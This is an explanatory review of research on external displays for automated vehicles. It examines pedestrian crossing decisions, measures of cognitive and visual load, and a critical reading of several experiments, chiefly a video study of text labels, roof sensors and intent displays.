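# Do more external signals on automated vehicles help pedestrians? Information overload, redundancy and design

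## How pedestrians read a vehicle, and how researchers measure load

Some automated vehicles, which drive themselves, use lights, text, symbols or sounds to signal to people outside. The device that does this is an external human-machine interface, which researchers usually shorten to eHMI. eHMIs attract interest because drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a look or a wave, and a vehicle with no driver offers neither. In 2020 Dey and colleagues classified 70 designs from industry and universities, as Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024) report in *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, a review of 54 papers.

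Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, animated a car with nobody in the driver's seat approaching a pedestrian at the edge of a two-way suburban road with no traffic light or crosswalk. The car comes from the left, starting 80 metres away at 50 km/h. It moves the same way in both versions of the video for the first three seconds. Then it either holds its speed, passing the pedestrian just under six seconds after the start, or brakes and stops four metres short. The pedestrian has to decide whether and when to step out. A lamp or a word on the front of the car might help them decide sooner, but it might also give them one more thing to look at as the car gets closer.

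### What movement already gives away

Pedestrians can get much of the information they need from a car's distance, speed and braking. Earlier experiments that Lyu and colleagues review suggest that people rely more on distance than on the time the car will take to arrive. This is risky because a car 40 metres away arrives in 4.8 seconds at 30 km/h but in 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h. Braking is the best evidence that a car is yielding. Pedestrians feel comfortable and set off quickly when a car slows early and gently, but hard braking makes them hold back.

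In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) tested how braking affects pedestrians' crossing decisions at a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain. Their car approached at 30 km/h and braked at either 0.9 or 1.8 metres per second squared. When it braked gently, the 18 participants decided to cross while it was farther away. Part of that difference arises because gentle braking from 30 km/h has to begin about 40 metres out, compared with about 20 metres for harder braking, so pedestrians can see earlier that the car is yielding.

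A pedestrian cannot tell from a car's movement whether it has detected them or is slowing for some other reason. It is unclear how much this matters to people. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, review one study in which pedestrians and cyclists cared more about whether the vehicle had detected them than about its intentions, and another in which participants ranked its intentions above detection.

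### Kinds of signal

Researchers divide a vehicle's cues into two kinds. The definitions here are those that Lyu and colleagues take from *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020). A movement cue, often called an "implicit cue" in the literature, is part of how the vehicle drives, and other people infer its intention from it. An explicit cue is meant to inform others and need not change the vehicle's motion. The "Smiling Car" from the Swedish firm Semcon gives both kinds when it slows for a pedestrian (a movement cue) and lights up a smile on its front display (an explicit cue).

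Explicit cues can show what a vehicle is, for instance that it drives itself (an identity cue), or what it is about to do (an intent cue). A single device can give both. Rouchitsas and Alm describe a light strip at the top of a windshield. Only the middle glowed to show that the car was in automated mode, and the glow spread outward to fill the strip when the car was about to yield.

Messages also differ in point of view. An egocentric message instructs the pedestrian, such as "Walk", while an allocentric message describes the vehicle, such as "Braking". In the experiments that Tran and colleagues review, people rated egocentric messages as clearer and responded to them faster. One explanation is that pedestrians don't have to work out what "Walk" means for them, as they do with "Braking". Design guidance has nevertheless moved away from instructions, because a car that displays "Walk" cannot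 guarantee that other vehicles will stop.

### Load and overload

Cognitive load is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) base their use of the term on the work of the psychologist John Sweller, who argued that working memory can process only so much at once and that complex tasks use up more of it. Visual load is a narrower term for how much looking a scene requires. Information overload occurs when more information arrives than a person can process in the time available, which makes their decisions worse. At a roadside, that time may be five or six seconds.

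A car without external signals is not necessarily the least demanding for pedestrians. Load comes from the whole task of working out what the car will do, and without a signal, pedestrians have to do this by watching the car. At the Alcalá crosswalk, Martín Serrano and colleagues fitted the car with a light that changed from red to green as it braked. People spent less time looking at the car when the light was in use, whether the car braked gently or hard. In a study by Tran and colleagues, participants wanted a display to show the car's intent at all times, not only while it was giving way. This preference doesn't measure load, but it is understandable, because a dark display could mean that the car will not yield or only that the display is off.

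Pedestrians can face many signals at once, most obviously when several vehicles signal at the same time. Designers also repeat a message on purpose, through a second cue or a second sense, which is called redundancy. The number of signals is therefore a poor guide to load, so researchers have to measure the load itself.

### Eyes, clocks and ratings

An eye tracker records many times a second where a person is looking. Software then identifies fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and assigns each to a region such as the grille or the windshield. Lyu and colleagues report the number of fixations and their average duration. They treat the number as a sign of how important or interesting a region is, and the average duration as a sign of how much effort it takes to process. Ten fixations of a fifth of a second and four of half a second both add up to two seconds of looking,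 but the first pattern suggests scanning and the second suggests something hard to make out. Studies that report only total gaze time cannot distinguish these patterns.

Decision time is measured from a chosen starting point until the pedestrian starts to cross, but studies use different starting points. Lyu and colleagues measure from when the car appears, so their figures include the three seconds before anyone could tell whether it would stop. Martín Serrano and colleagues measure from when the pedestrian first sees the car. Decision times can therefore be compared between conditions within either study, but comparing raw times across the two is of little use.

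Gap acceptance is a measure of how close a car can be, in metres or seconds, when a person still chooses to cross. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) tested 24 people on a closed road using a version of this measure called the critical gap, which is roughly the smallest gap a person will accept. Accepting a small gap is dangerous if the car will not stop, but if the car is stopping, a small distance when the person decides may only mean that they waited until they were sure.

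To measure perceived clarity, Lyu and colleagues asked participants to rate the clarity of the vehicle's message from 1 to 9 after each video. A high score shows that people felt sure of the meaning, though they may have misunderstood it.

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA credits to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center, who developed it in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure ("temporal demand"), the person's own performance, effort and frustration. The person rates each from 0 to 100, and a worse performance gets a higher number. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score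 is

W = (r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + r₆w₆) / 15

where r is a rating and w its weight. Suppose a pedestrian fills in the form after a tense crossing:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Own performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 840 |

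The weighted score is 840 / 15 = 56. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 43, because it is pulled down by physical demand, which hardly matters to someone standing at a kerb. Some researchers use this plain average, called the "raw" TLX, because the two scores often correlate closely. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping the weights because the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases.

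The questionnaire is poorly suited to studying crossings because a crossing lasts seconds and people fill in the form afterwards. NASA found that people lost little accuracy by rating a task later, but those people were in helicopter and control-room simulations and had a visual replay to help them remember. Ye and colleagues handed out the form after each of 18 crossings, which at least kept the delay short.

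### Why a long look is hard to interpret

In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions with an Automated Vehicle*, Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020) tried to find out what it means when pedestrians look at a vehicle for longer. Ten people each walked past a robotic wheelchair about 40 times. In the first half of the encounters, a person rode and steered it. In the second half, it was empty and appeared to drive itself, although an experimenter could stop it by remote control. After each encounter, participants rated how well they had understood the wheelchair's intentions. Lower ratings went with longer gazes when the wheelchair was empty (a correlation of −0.53), but the relationship was weaker when it had a rider (−0.19). In interviews, most participants said they had given the ridden wheelchair little attention because they trusted the rider to avoid them.

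Pedestrians can look at a vehicle for longer because they find it hard to interpret, but trust also affects how long they look, and curiosity may too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have looked at the empty wheelchair out of curiosity. All participants also encountered the wheelchair with a rider first, so the order of the trials could explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

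The video experiment produced a similar puzzle. Among yielding cars, the only one with a human driver drew the longest average fixations on the windshield, even though it was the most familiar sight. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the driver stood out because he appeared in only a fifth of the videos and wore red, and that he may have confused people by never moving. These explanations have little to do with how demanding a driver is in real traffic.

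Waiting is ambiguous in the same way. People may wait because they are confused, because they are careful, or because the design makes them. Tran and colleagues describe an interface that combined street lights, a mechanical hand on the car and a phone alert. Participants found it slow because they had to wait for every go-ahead signal.

A short look is not always a good sign either. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, when one lane of vehicles carried a display, average waiting fell from 11.7 seconds to 7.6 with an egocentric message, and they count this as lower cognitive load. They also classify a pedestrian as misled by a display when both looking and waiting are unusually short in front of vehicles that are not going to yield. Both readings are reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether the car was going to stop.

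It therefore helps to distinguish three outcomes that studies often conflate: more looking, slower decisions and worse decisions. Lyu and colleagues found that a text label and a roof sensor made people look more at a yielding car without slowing their decisions, yet they warn of possible delays. A slower decision may delay a pedestrian by a second without reducing safety. A worse decision means stepping in front of a car that will not stop or, less seriously, missing a safe chance to cross, and it can be made quickly. In work that Tran and colleagues cite, a display that did not show whom it was addressing made people more willing to cross even when the car was yielding to someone else.

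Ye and colleagues measure bad crossing decisions separately, using post-encroachment time, which is the interval between the pedestrian leaving the spot where the two paths cross and the vehicle reaching it. They class anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

### Video, virtual reality and the road

In a video study, the participant sits at a screen and presses a key when it seems safe to cross. Every participant sees an identical approach, the eye tracker works well because the head stays still, and one person can complete 50 trials in a session. However, participants are in no danger, and Lyu and colleagues accept that theirs may have felt less at risk than they would on a street. Virtual reality places the participant inside the scene, often on foot, at moderate cost and with no chance of injury. In *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*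 (2024), Tran, Parker and Tomitsch found 31 such experiments from 2010 to 2020.

Road studies involve real vehicles and some real risk. Most use the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person drives a car that participants believe is automated. Safety rules may prevent the behaviour being studied. For example, *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises an earlier crosswalk experiment in which the pedestrian never crossed in front of the car.

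The choice of method can change the results. In *Comparison of methods to evaluate the influence of an automated vehicle's driving behavior*, Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020) ran the same study design in four settings: two kinds of video, virtual reality and a Wizard of Oz car. Participants pressed a button once they recognised what the car intended. Both the time they took and the share who got it right differed between settings. By contrast, a 2018 comparison by Bhagavathula and colleagues, cited in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality and interpretable deep learning* (2020), found no significant difference between virtual and real settings in people's intention to cross or their sense of risk.

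The Alcalá experiment bears most directly on external interfaces, because the same 18 people also crossed a virtual copy of the same crosswalk. Without the light, they let the car come closer in virtual reality than on the real road before deciding to cross. With the light, Martín Serrano and colleagues found no clear difference between the two settings. Virtual reality seems to have made people warier of a car with no signal, which gives a display more hesitation to reduce. When the car braked hard, the light led people to decide earlier in virtual reality but had no detectable effect on the real road. With 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect there.

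## A field test in which most people saw the display and few used it

Another road test, years before the Alcalá experiment, suggested that people may notice a display and then decide without using it. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, of Duke University, published it in 2017, and researchers who doubt the value of external interfaces still cite it.

Fifty people took part. In *Making driverless cars safe for pedestrians*, an article for general readers, Clamann (2017) explains that the team disguised a van to look driverless. An LED panel on the radiator grille showed either advice or the van's current speed, in black and white. The advice was a pedestrian crossing sign if the person could cross, and the same sign crossed out if not. For comparison, the van also drove without a display. According to Rouchitsas and Alm, the van approached at 24 or 40 km/h, and participants crossed either at a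 crosswalk with no traffic light or at a place where crossing was prohibited.

Neither display had a statistically significant effect on decision time, which the researchers measured from the moment a person looked at the display until they started to cross. The interviews suggest why. In the slides *Did It See Me?*, Clamann (2017) reports that 76% of participants had seen the display but only 12% had used it to decide. With 50 participants, that is 38 people and six. Asked for the main piece of information behind their decision, participants gave these answers:

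| Main information used | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Distance of the vehicle | 56% |
| Speed of the vehicle | 46% |
| Density of traffic | 24% |
| Display | 4% |

The shares add up to 130%, so some people must have given more than one reason. Even so, only two people in 50 named the display as a main reason.

Nearly half the participants (46%) nevertheless said that using a display makes the decision easier. Some may have been thinking of displays in general. Others may have decided from the van's movement and then been reassured when the display confirmed their decision. Such confirmation could make crossing more comfortable without making it quicker, so measuring decision time would not capture the benefit.

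### How much the test can bear

A non-significant result from 50 people does not rule out a small effect. The interview figures are also rough, because six people out of 50 is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 24%. People can misjudge what influenced them, although here their accounts are consistent with the decision times.

The way the researchers timed decisions may have hidden some benefit. If a display catches someone's eye while the van is still far away, timing starts earlier and the decision looks slower, even if the person steps out when they would have without the display.

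The speed display was also an odd test of whether vehicles should communicate their intentions. Clamann's slides describe this type of display as showing "vehicle intent", but it only shows the van's speed, which pedestrians already judge by eye, and they still have to work out whether the van will stop.

Legibility is a more general problem. US guidance for fixed pedestrian signals is based on a viewing distance of 100 feet, or about 30 metres. Clamann calculates that letters must be six inches high to be read at that distance, which makes the phrase "Safe to cross" 47 inches wide. With the nine-inch letters that the national manual on road signs calls for, the phrase would be almost 1.8 metres wide at the same proportions, about the width of a car. Clamann expects that a moving vehicle would need even larger letters. A van travelling at 40 km/h covers the last 30 metres in 2.7 seconds.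 By the time pedestrians can read such a message, they have probably been watching the van for several seconds and may have already decided whether to cross. The Duke panel showed a symbol or a number, which takes less room than a phrase, but pedestrians could also use other cues that are visible from much farther away.

Participants were also new to the displays, and people might use a signal more once it is familiar. But in a Virginia Tech project for the Safe-D research programme, relatively few participants understood the displays even after seeing them several times, and the researchers concluded that road users may need training.

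### The case for movement alone

Clamann's explanation is that most people relied on the crossing strategies they already had, such as judging speed and distance. If people generally cross this way, a driverless vehicle may need no extra signal as long as people can read its movements.

Observations of ordinary traffic support this view. Lee and colleagues (2021) found that road users today rarely signal to each other explicitly, which suggests that automated vehicles have few driver signals to replace. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites their work, among other studies, as evidence that pedestrians have long relied on a vehicle's distance, speed and deceleration.

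"Ghost driver" studies test the same idea by disguising the driver as a car seat, so the car appears empty. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and the University of California, San Diego, have driven such cars on public roads. Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) and Moore and colleagues (2019) both used this method, and *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* cites them as evidence that pedestrians still rely on movement when they can see no driver.

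Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the driver leaves no social void that extra communication has to fill. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) adds that earlier research suggests displays shorten a crossing by about one second, and that one could argue this is too little to justify the cost of installing them.

These studies are limited because the hidden driver still brakes and edges forward like a human. The results show that pedestrians can manage without seeing the driver's face. They provide much less evidence about whether pedestrians can interpret the movements of a car whose software brakes later or more abruptly than a human would, or stops for reasons that nobody on the pavement can see.

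Researchers also disagree about how rare explicit signals are. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in *eHMI*, cite several studies as confirming that non-verbal cues are present in most interactions between pedestrians and drivers. Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as cues. Carmona and colleagues include a pedestrian's attempt to make eye contact, but a pedestrian who turns towards the driver also sees the car's distance and speed, so an observer could count the turn as communication or as a check on the car.

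How often people signal is also a poor measure of how much signals matter. Most crossings are easy and require no gestures. Carmona and colleagues note that drivers use gestures to resolve situations that might otherwise be ambiguous. If gestures are concentrated in those cases, they could be rare and still prevent some of the worst misunderstandings.

### The reply: a display can do what a driver cannot

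De Winter and Dodou (2022) set out the arguments on both sides in *External human-machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?*. As Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) summarise them in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, critics argue that pedestrians already read a vehicle mainly by its movement, that the great variety of designs creates unresolvable dilemmas, and that displays compete for limited visual attention, which risks confusion and overreliance.

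Supporters answer that a display can substitute for eye contact and correct misreadings of a car's movement. It can also show more than whether the car is stopping or going, such as whether the car is driving itself, and road users say they want it. Most ambitiously, supporters claim that displays and movement together could achieve "superhuman performance", meaning an automated vehicle could communicate better than any human driver.

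That last claim changes what the evidence on movement can prove. Pedestrians rely on speed and distance partly because they have had little else to go on, and they misjudge both. Movement also gives information late, because until it brakes, a car that is already set to stop looks the same as one that isn't.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 km/h decides to yield when it is 50 metres from a pedestrian. If it brakes fairly hard, at 1.8 metres per second squared, it doesn't need to start until it is about 20 metres away. It takes 3.6 seconds to cover the 30 metres before that, during which its movement doesn't show that it will stop. A display could tell the pedestrian immediately. A human driver might do the same with a wave, but only if the pedestrian could see it from 50 metres away.

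This argument also helps explain the road tests. The speed display on the Duke van gave no advance notice of a stop. At Alcalá, the light changed as the car braked, so it repeated what the car's movement was beginning to show. Neither signal is a good test of a display that tells pedestrians something before they can see it. However, an early signal also carries a risk, because a pedestrian who trusts it may step out before the car starts to slow.

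A laboratory study that Rouchitsas and Alm describe provides evidence that displays can add to the information in a car's movement. Participants watched real-world videos of an approaching car and judged as quickly as they could whether it was slowing down. They recognised braking faster when a green lamp above the front number plate lit up as soon as the car began to brake. Once they were used to the lamp, though, they were slower to recognise braking without it. Critics of displays can point to this dependence, which would matter most while only some cars had the lamp.

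The two sides agree that pedestrians rely mainly on vehicle movement today, but they disagree about what a display is for. Observations of traffic and hidden-driver studies give good reason to think that pedestrians lose little when a human driver's gestures are gone, so there is little for a display to replace. These studies provide little evidence about displays that tell people things no driver could, because nobody in them received that kind of information. The critics' worry about attention applies to both kinds of display, and only experiments that compare a display with no display can show whether the information is worth the attention it takes.

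### Display against no display

Most such experiments favour the display, at least when the car is going to yield. In a virtual reality experiment that Rouchitsas and Alm review, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The display made them feel safe for longer when the car yielded, but made no difference when it did not. Designers would want this result, since the display reassured participants only when crossing was safe.

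More recent experiments also report benefits:

- In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), pedestrians took an average of 10.06 seconds over an encounter with a vehicle that had no display. An ordinary display cut this by about 12.8%, or 1.3 seconds. That is roughly half the standard deviation of the times without a display, a moderate effect.
- *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that people crossed earlier and more confidently with a display, and reported more trust and a better understanding of the vehicle.
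- Jansen (2026) ran a virtual reality experiment in which 40 people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. A display that showed the automated vehicle's intention made them feel safer and trust the vehicle more.

The size of the benefit varies widely. The Duke test found no significant change in decision time, while the earlier research behind the cost argument suggests a saving of about one second. Ye and colleagues found a four-second cut in waiting, but their pedestrians faced a stream of vehicles and so had more waiting time to save than pedestrians facing a single van.

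The experiment with the 1.3-second saving had a second scenario, which focused on safety. There, an ordinary display that switched on at a fixed distance appeared to increase visual load and distract pedestrians from the surrounding traffic, although the same kind of display had sped up crossing in the first scenario.

In their 2026 review of 620 publications, Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which would pool the results of many studies into an average effect, but decided it was not feasible. Studies used the same name for different measures, took place in settings ranging from virtual reality to real roads, and sometimes left out effect sizes. The reviewers concluded that pooling such results would introduce bias. An average would also be hard to use because it would mix lamps with text and gentle braking with hard braking.

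The same review, which synthesises 55 earlier reviews, is too strong in listing as a point of broad agreement that vehicles with interfaces "consistently" produce safer and more efficient interactions than vehicles without them. Its source for this claim, Rouchitsas and Alm, found benefits in most of the studies they covered but concluded that tests of physical prototypes gave no clear picture. The more convincing results came from tests on screens and in virtual reality.

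The field tests that Rouchitsas and Alm review had different results. In one, a supposedly automated car carried cardboard signs with text and a symbol, and played traffic-light sounds. Pedestrians were more confident about crossing with a signal to go, and more hesitant with a signal to stop, than with no signal. In another, people who met a car with a moving light bar on its roof found the lights hard to understand and only partly trustworthy. Both tests used passers-by whom the researchers had not screened, and Rouchitsas and Alm advise caution about the results. Even so, there is little reason to expect the same result from a plain "Please go" and an unfamiliar pattern of lights.

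*Pedestrians' Interaction with eHMI-equipped Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2025 review by Man, Huang and colleagues, examined 38 articles in detail and found that experiments still often rely on virtual reality and video, which do not fully reproduce real roads. In a virtual street with one car and little else to watch, a display is hard to miss, and participants may guess that it is the point of the experiment. The Duke test suggests that getting pedestrians to notice a display is easier than getting them to use it. Three-quarters of the participants saw the panel on a real road, but most of them still decided by watching the van.

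Driverless taxis could provide a better test, because people meet them repeatedly while going about their day. Tran and colleagues classify only ten papers in their 2026 review as studies of real-world deployment or on-road testing. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement to signal to pedestrians, while Waymo's cars in the United States also use a display on the roof. The Chinese services show that a company can operate without a dedicated display, but comparing them with Waymo would tell us little about the display's effect, because the streets, driving software and pedestrians' habits also differ. A fairer test would be to switch the display on and off across the same fleet on the same streets, and record when people step out and how close the cars come to them.

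## A text label, a roof sensor and a yielding display on one car

A pedestrian might notice more than the display on an automated car. Test cars from Baidu Apollo, Pony.ai and Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, have sensors that stick up from the roof, and text or logos that serve as identity cues by marking the cars as automated. The sensors detect other road users, but they also hint that the car drives itself. A pedestrian can't tell from any of these features whether the car will stop.

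Lyu and colleagues designed their video experiment to find out how such features affect pedestrians. They recruited 61 people aged 18 to 27 and lost one person's data to a software fault. The other 60 each watched 50 videos: five exteriors on a yielding car and the same five on a car that did not yield, with five repeats of each. The exteriors built up one feature at a time:

1. a car with a human driver
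2. the same car with nobody in the driver's seat
3. the driverless car with a text label on its hood
4. the driverless car with the label and a radar sensor on its roof
5. the driverless car with the label, the sensor and a display in its grille

The display pulsed in cyan once every two seconds. It showed moving pedestrian icons if the car was yielding and a flashing automated-vehicle icon if it was not.

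Adding the features one at a time isolates what each one adds. For example, comparing the labelled car with the plain driverless car shows the effect of the label. But no car had the display alone, so the experiment can't show whether the display would work as well, or better, without the label and sensor. Testing that would have required one more exterior and ten more videos per person.

### Deciding while the car brakes

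The yielding car brakes at 2.78 metres per second squared, which takes 10 km/h off its speed every second. Its approach therefore looks like this:

| Time | Distance from pedestrian | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80 m | 50 km/h | Car appears |
| 3 s | 39 m | 50 km/h | Braking starts; display lights up, if there is one |
| 5 s | 17 m | 30 km/h | |
| 6 s | 10 m | 20 km/h | |
| 7.5 s | 4.3 m | 5 km/h | Average decision with the display |
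| 8 s | 4 m | 0 | Car stops |
| 8.6 s | 4 m | 0 | Average decision with any other exterior |

With the first four exteriors, the average key press came about 0.6 seconds after the car had stopped. With the display, it came half a second before. The label, the sensor and the missing driver made almost no difference to timing:

| Exterior | Decision time, yielding | Clarity, yielding (1–9) | Clarity, not yielding (1–9) |
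|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 8.61 s | 7.47 | 5.83 |
| No driver | 8.62 s | 7.22 | 5.74 |
| Label added | 8.61 s | 7.10 | 5.68 |
| Roof sensor added | 8.65 s | 7.37 | 5.77 |
| Display added | 7.52 s | 8.73 | 7.35 |

The display saved pedestrians about 1.1 seconds, close to the saving of about one second in earlier research. They still relied mostly on the car's movement. The display lit up as soon as the car began to brake, so anyone who trusted it completely could have set off at three seconds. On average, people waited another four and a half seconds and watched the car slow almost to a halt.

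Individual times varied widely around this average. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 2.0 seconds with the display, compared with 1.4 for the plain driverless car. Some people evidently acted on the display early, while others waited much as they would have without it. The average distance at which people set off also suggests this. It was 9.7 metres with the display, a point the car reaches at about six seconds while still travelling at 20 km/h, and between 6.2 and 7.1 metres with the other exteriors.

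The car's exterior accounted for 6.6% of the variation in decision time and 12.1% of the variation in clarity ratings (partial eta squared). Most of the variation came from differences between people and between trials. Whether the car yielded mattered far more than its exterior. Over 90% of participants crossed in front of the car when it yielded, and 92% waited for it to pass when it did not.

When the car did not yield, the exterior had no significant effect on decision time. The display still raised the clarity rating by about 1.6 points, yet slightly more people crossed in front of the car when it had the display. The icon for not stopping had the same colour, position and pulse as the icon for stopping, and it showed what the car was, with no instruction to wait. Some participants may have wrongly felt sure that the car would stop.

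The increase could also be chance. The sample sizes imply that people pressed the key in the first three seconds in 18 of the 300 trials with this car, compared with 9 to 13 for each of the other non-yielding cars. The display was still dark at that point, so it cannot have caused those presses.

### Sixty people, 1,444 trials

Lyu and colleagues report their test of decision time for yielding cars as F(4, 1439). The second number shows that the analysis treated 1,444 key presses as independent observations, although they came from 60 people who each contributed up to 25. A cautious person tends to be cautious every time, so five presses by one person give less information than single presses by five people. A standard repeated-measures test on each person's averages would have given F(4, 236). The road experiment in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* used that kind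 of test, with F(4, 92) for its 24 participants.

Counting every trial separately could have hidden real effects, because steady differences between people add noise that a repeated-measures test would remove. But if people differ in how they react to the display, it makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

The display's effect on timing, a difference of 1.1 seconds, would be more than three times its standard error even if each person's five presses counted as only one. Smaller differences are less certain, particularly because the follow-up comparisons used Fisher's least significant difference test, which does not correct for the number of comparisons. The five exteriors give ten pairs to compare, and each comparison could produce a false positive.

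Lyu and colleagues report that the labelled car was rated significantly less clear than both the car with a driver and the car with a label and a sensor. The second difference is about a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, and it would probably not stay significant after a correction for ten comparisons. Comparing the labelled car with the plain driverless car isolates the effect of the label, and they found no significant loss of clarity there. Those two scores differ by 0.12 points, less than the standard error of the difference. The car with both label and sensor scored slightly higher than the plain driverless car. These ratings give little support to the paper's conclusion that labels and sensors reduce clarity.

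### Does the label add visual load?

Eye tracking provides the stronger evidence against labels. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people whose recordings were too patchy and counted fixations on the grille, hood and windshield from three seconds onward. Among yielding cars, the two with a label but no display drew the most fixations. The extra fixations were on the hood, where the label was, so people were almost certainly looking at the text.

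Two things weaken the conclusion that the label was a burden. The exterior accounted for only 0.9% of the variation in the number of fixations. This analysis also had a more serious problem with repeated measurements than the analysis of decision time. Its reported values imply that it treated about 3,100 measurements from 55 people as independent, with up to three measurements from the same few seconds of video.

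The label also drew extra looks when the car was yielding, but the exterior had no significant effect on the number of fixations when it was not. A pedestrian watching a car brake for five seconds has time to read a word on its hood, and may do so for lack of anything else to do. If reading the label had used up attention that people needed, they should have decided more slowly, but decisions took 8.61 seconds with the label and 8.62 without it. The standard errors make a delay of more than about a quarter of a second unlikely. A label could still distract pedestrians on a street with more to watch, since this experiment had only one car on an otherwise empty road.

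The number and length of fixations gave conflicting results. Among the yielding cars, the car with a driver had the longest fixations on average but some of the fewest. If longer fixations mean harder processing, an ordinary car with a driver was the hardest yielding car to process. The driver's red clothes and stillness may explain this, but if such details can affect fixation length, long fixations are weak evidence that a label is hard to process. Fixations on the hood were also longer for the car with a driver than for the plain driverless car, though neither hood had anything written on it.

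The case against the roof sensor is weaker still. Participants looked at the roof in only 8% of trials, compared with more than 80% for each of the other regions, so Lyu and colleagues left it out of their statistical tests. The extra fixations on the car with the sensor were on its hood, where it had the same label as the car before it. People may have seen the sensor out of the corner of their eye, but the experiment provides no real evidence that it took up their attention.

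### Why the car with the most features needed less looking

The car with the label, sensor and display drew fewer fixations than the other two labelled cars, and fixations on it were the shortest on average of any car. If every feature added to the load, it should have drawn the most fixations. People looked at its grille more and its windshield less, and the extra fixations on the hood disappeared even though the label was still there.

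A likely explanation is that pedestrians look at a car to find out whether it will stop. The label helps only indirectly, because someone who knows that the car drives itself still has to guess what it will do. The pedestrian icon shows directly whether the car will stop, so pedestrians have less reason to look for a driver or examine the hood and other parts of the car.

The lower number of fixations may also partly reflect quicker decisions. The trial seems to have ended when the participant pressed the key, and people pressed it sooner with the display. Counting from three seconds, they had about 4.5 seconds to look at this car and 5.6 seconds to look at the others, which is 20% less time. Dividing the number of fixations by the time available would account for this difference, but Lyu and colleagues do not report that rate.

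The shorter average fixations are harder to explain this way, because they don't depend directly on how long the trial lasts. They might reflect the signal's format. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Eisma and colleagues (2023) in which people responded equally quickly to a flashing display and a text display, but the text held their attention for longer. Short fixations on a pulsing icon may therefore mean that the icon was easy to understand, or only that it had no text to read.

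Lyu and colleagues conclude that a display "mitigates the adverse effects" of labels and sensors. In practice, adding a good intent cue to a car that already has a label seems to help. But their wording suggests more specifically that the display cancels out an adverse effect of the label. To show this, they would have needed to compare the label's effect on cars with and without a display.

### What people say about labels and what they do

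After the videos, participants rated how important various cues had been to their decisions. Their answers don't match their behaviour:

| Cue | Share who called it important | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the car yields | over 95% | 4.60 |
| Speed | over 95% | 4.48 |
| Distance | 85% | 4.28 |
| Text label | 68% | 4.05 |
| Display | 65% | 3.82 |
| Time until the car arrives | 69% | 3.80 |
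| Roof sensor | 47% | 3.50 |
| Human driver | 41% | 3.22 |

People rated the label slightly above the display, although only the display affected when they crossed. Lyu and colleagues write that every movement cue scored higher than every explicit cue, but in their figures the label and the display both scored higher than one movement cue, the time until the car arrives.

The same gap had appeared on a real road six years earlier. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues put "self-driving" signs on a white Toyota Prius, either on the roof or on the hood and door. A man in the driver's seat pretended not to pay attention while the passenger drove with a joystick. Participants stood with their backs to the road until the car was 70 metres away, then turned, walked to the kerb and stepped back at the last moment they would still have crossed.

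Of the 24 participants, 20 noticed the signs, and 14 of those said the signs had influenced them. Lyu and colleagues cite this as 70% of participants, but it is 58% of the whole group. The distance at which people stepped back hardly changed. Measured from video, it was 18.0 metres from the left and 20.9 from the right for a joystick-driven car with no signs and an attentive driver, and 19.7 and 19.6 metres with the roof sign. The standard deviations were mostly between 5 and 10 metres, so the experiment could have missed a shift of a metre or two. It also can't separate the effect of the signs from that of the inattentive driver.

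People may be poor judges of what influences them. But a label could also affect many people without changing the average, if it makes some bolder and others more hesitant. The explanations that Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues collected fit the second possibility. Seven people said the signs made them more careful or made them feel uncertain or less safe, while three thought the signs meant the car would stop for them.

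The decision times in the video experiment weakly suggest the same thing. Average times were almost identical with and without the label, but the standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds with it and 1.4 without it. Comparing each participant's times with and without the label would show whether some people consistently sped up and others slowed down. Lyu and colleagues collected the data for this comparison but do not report it.

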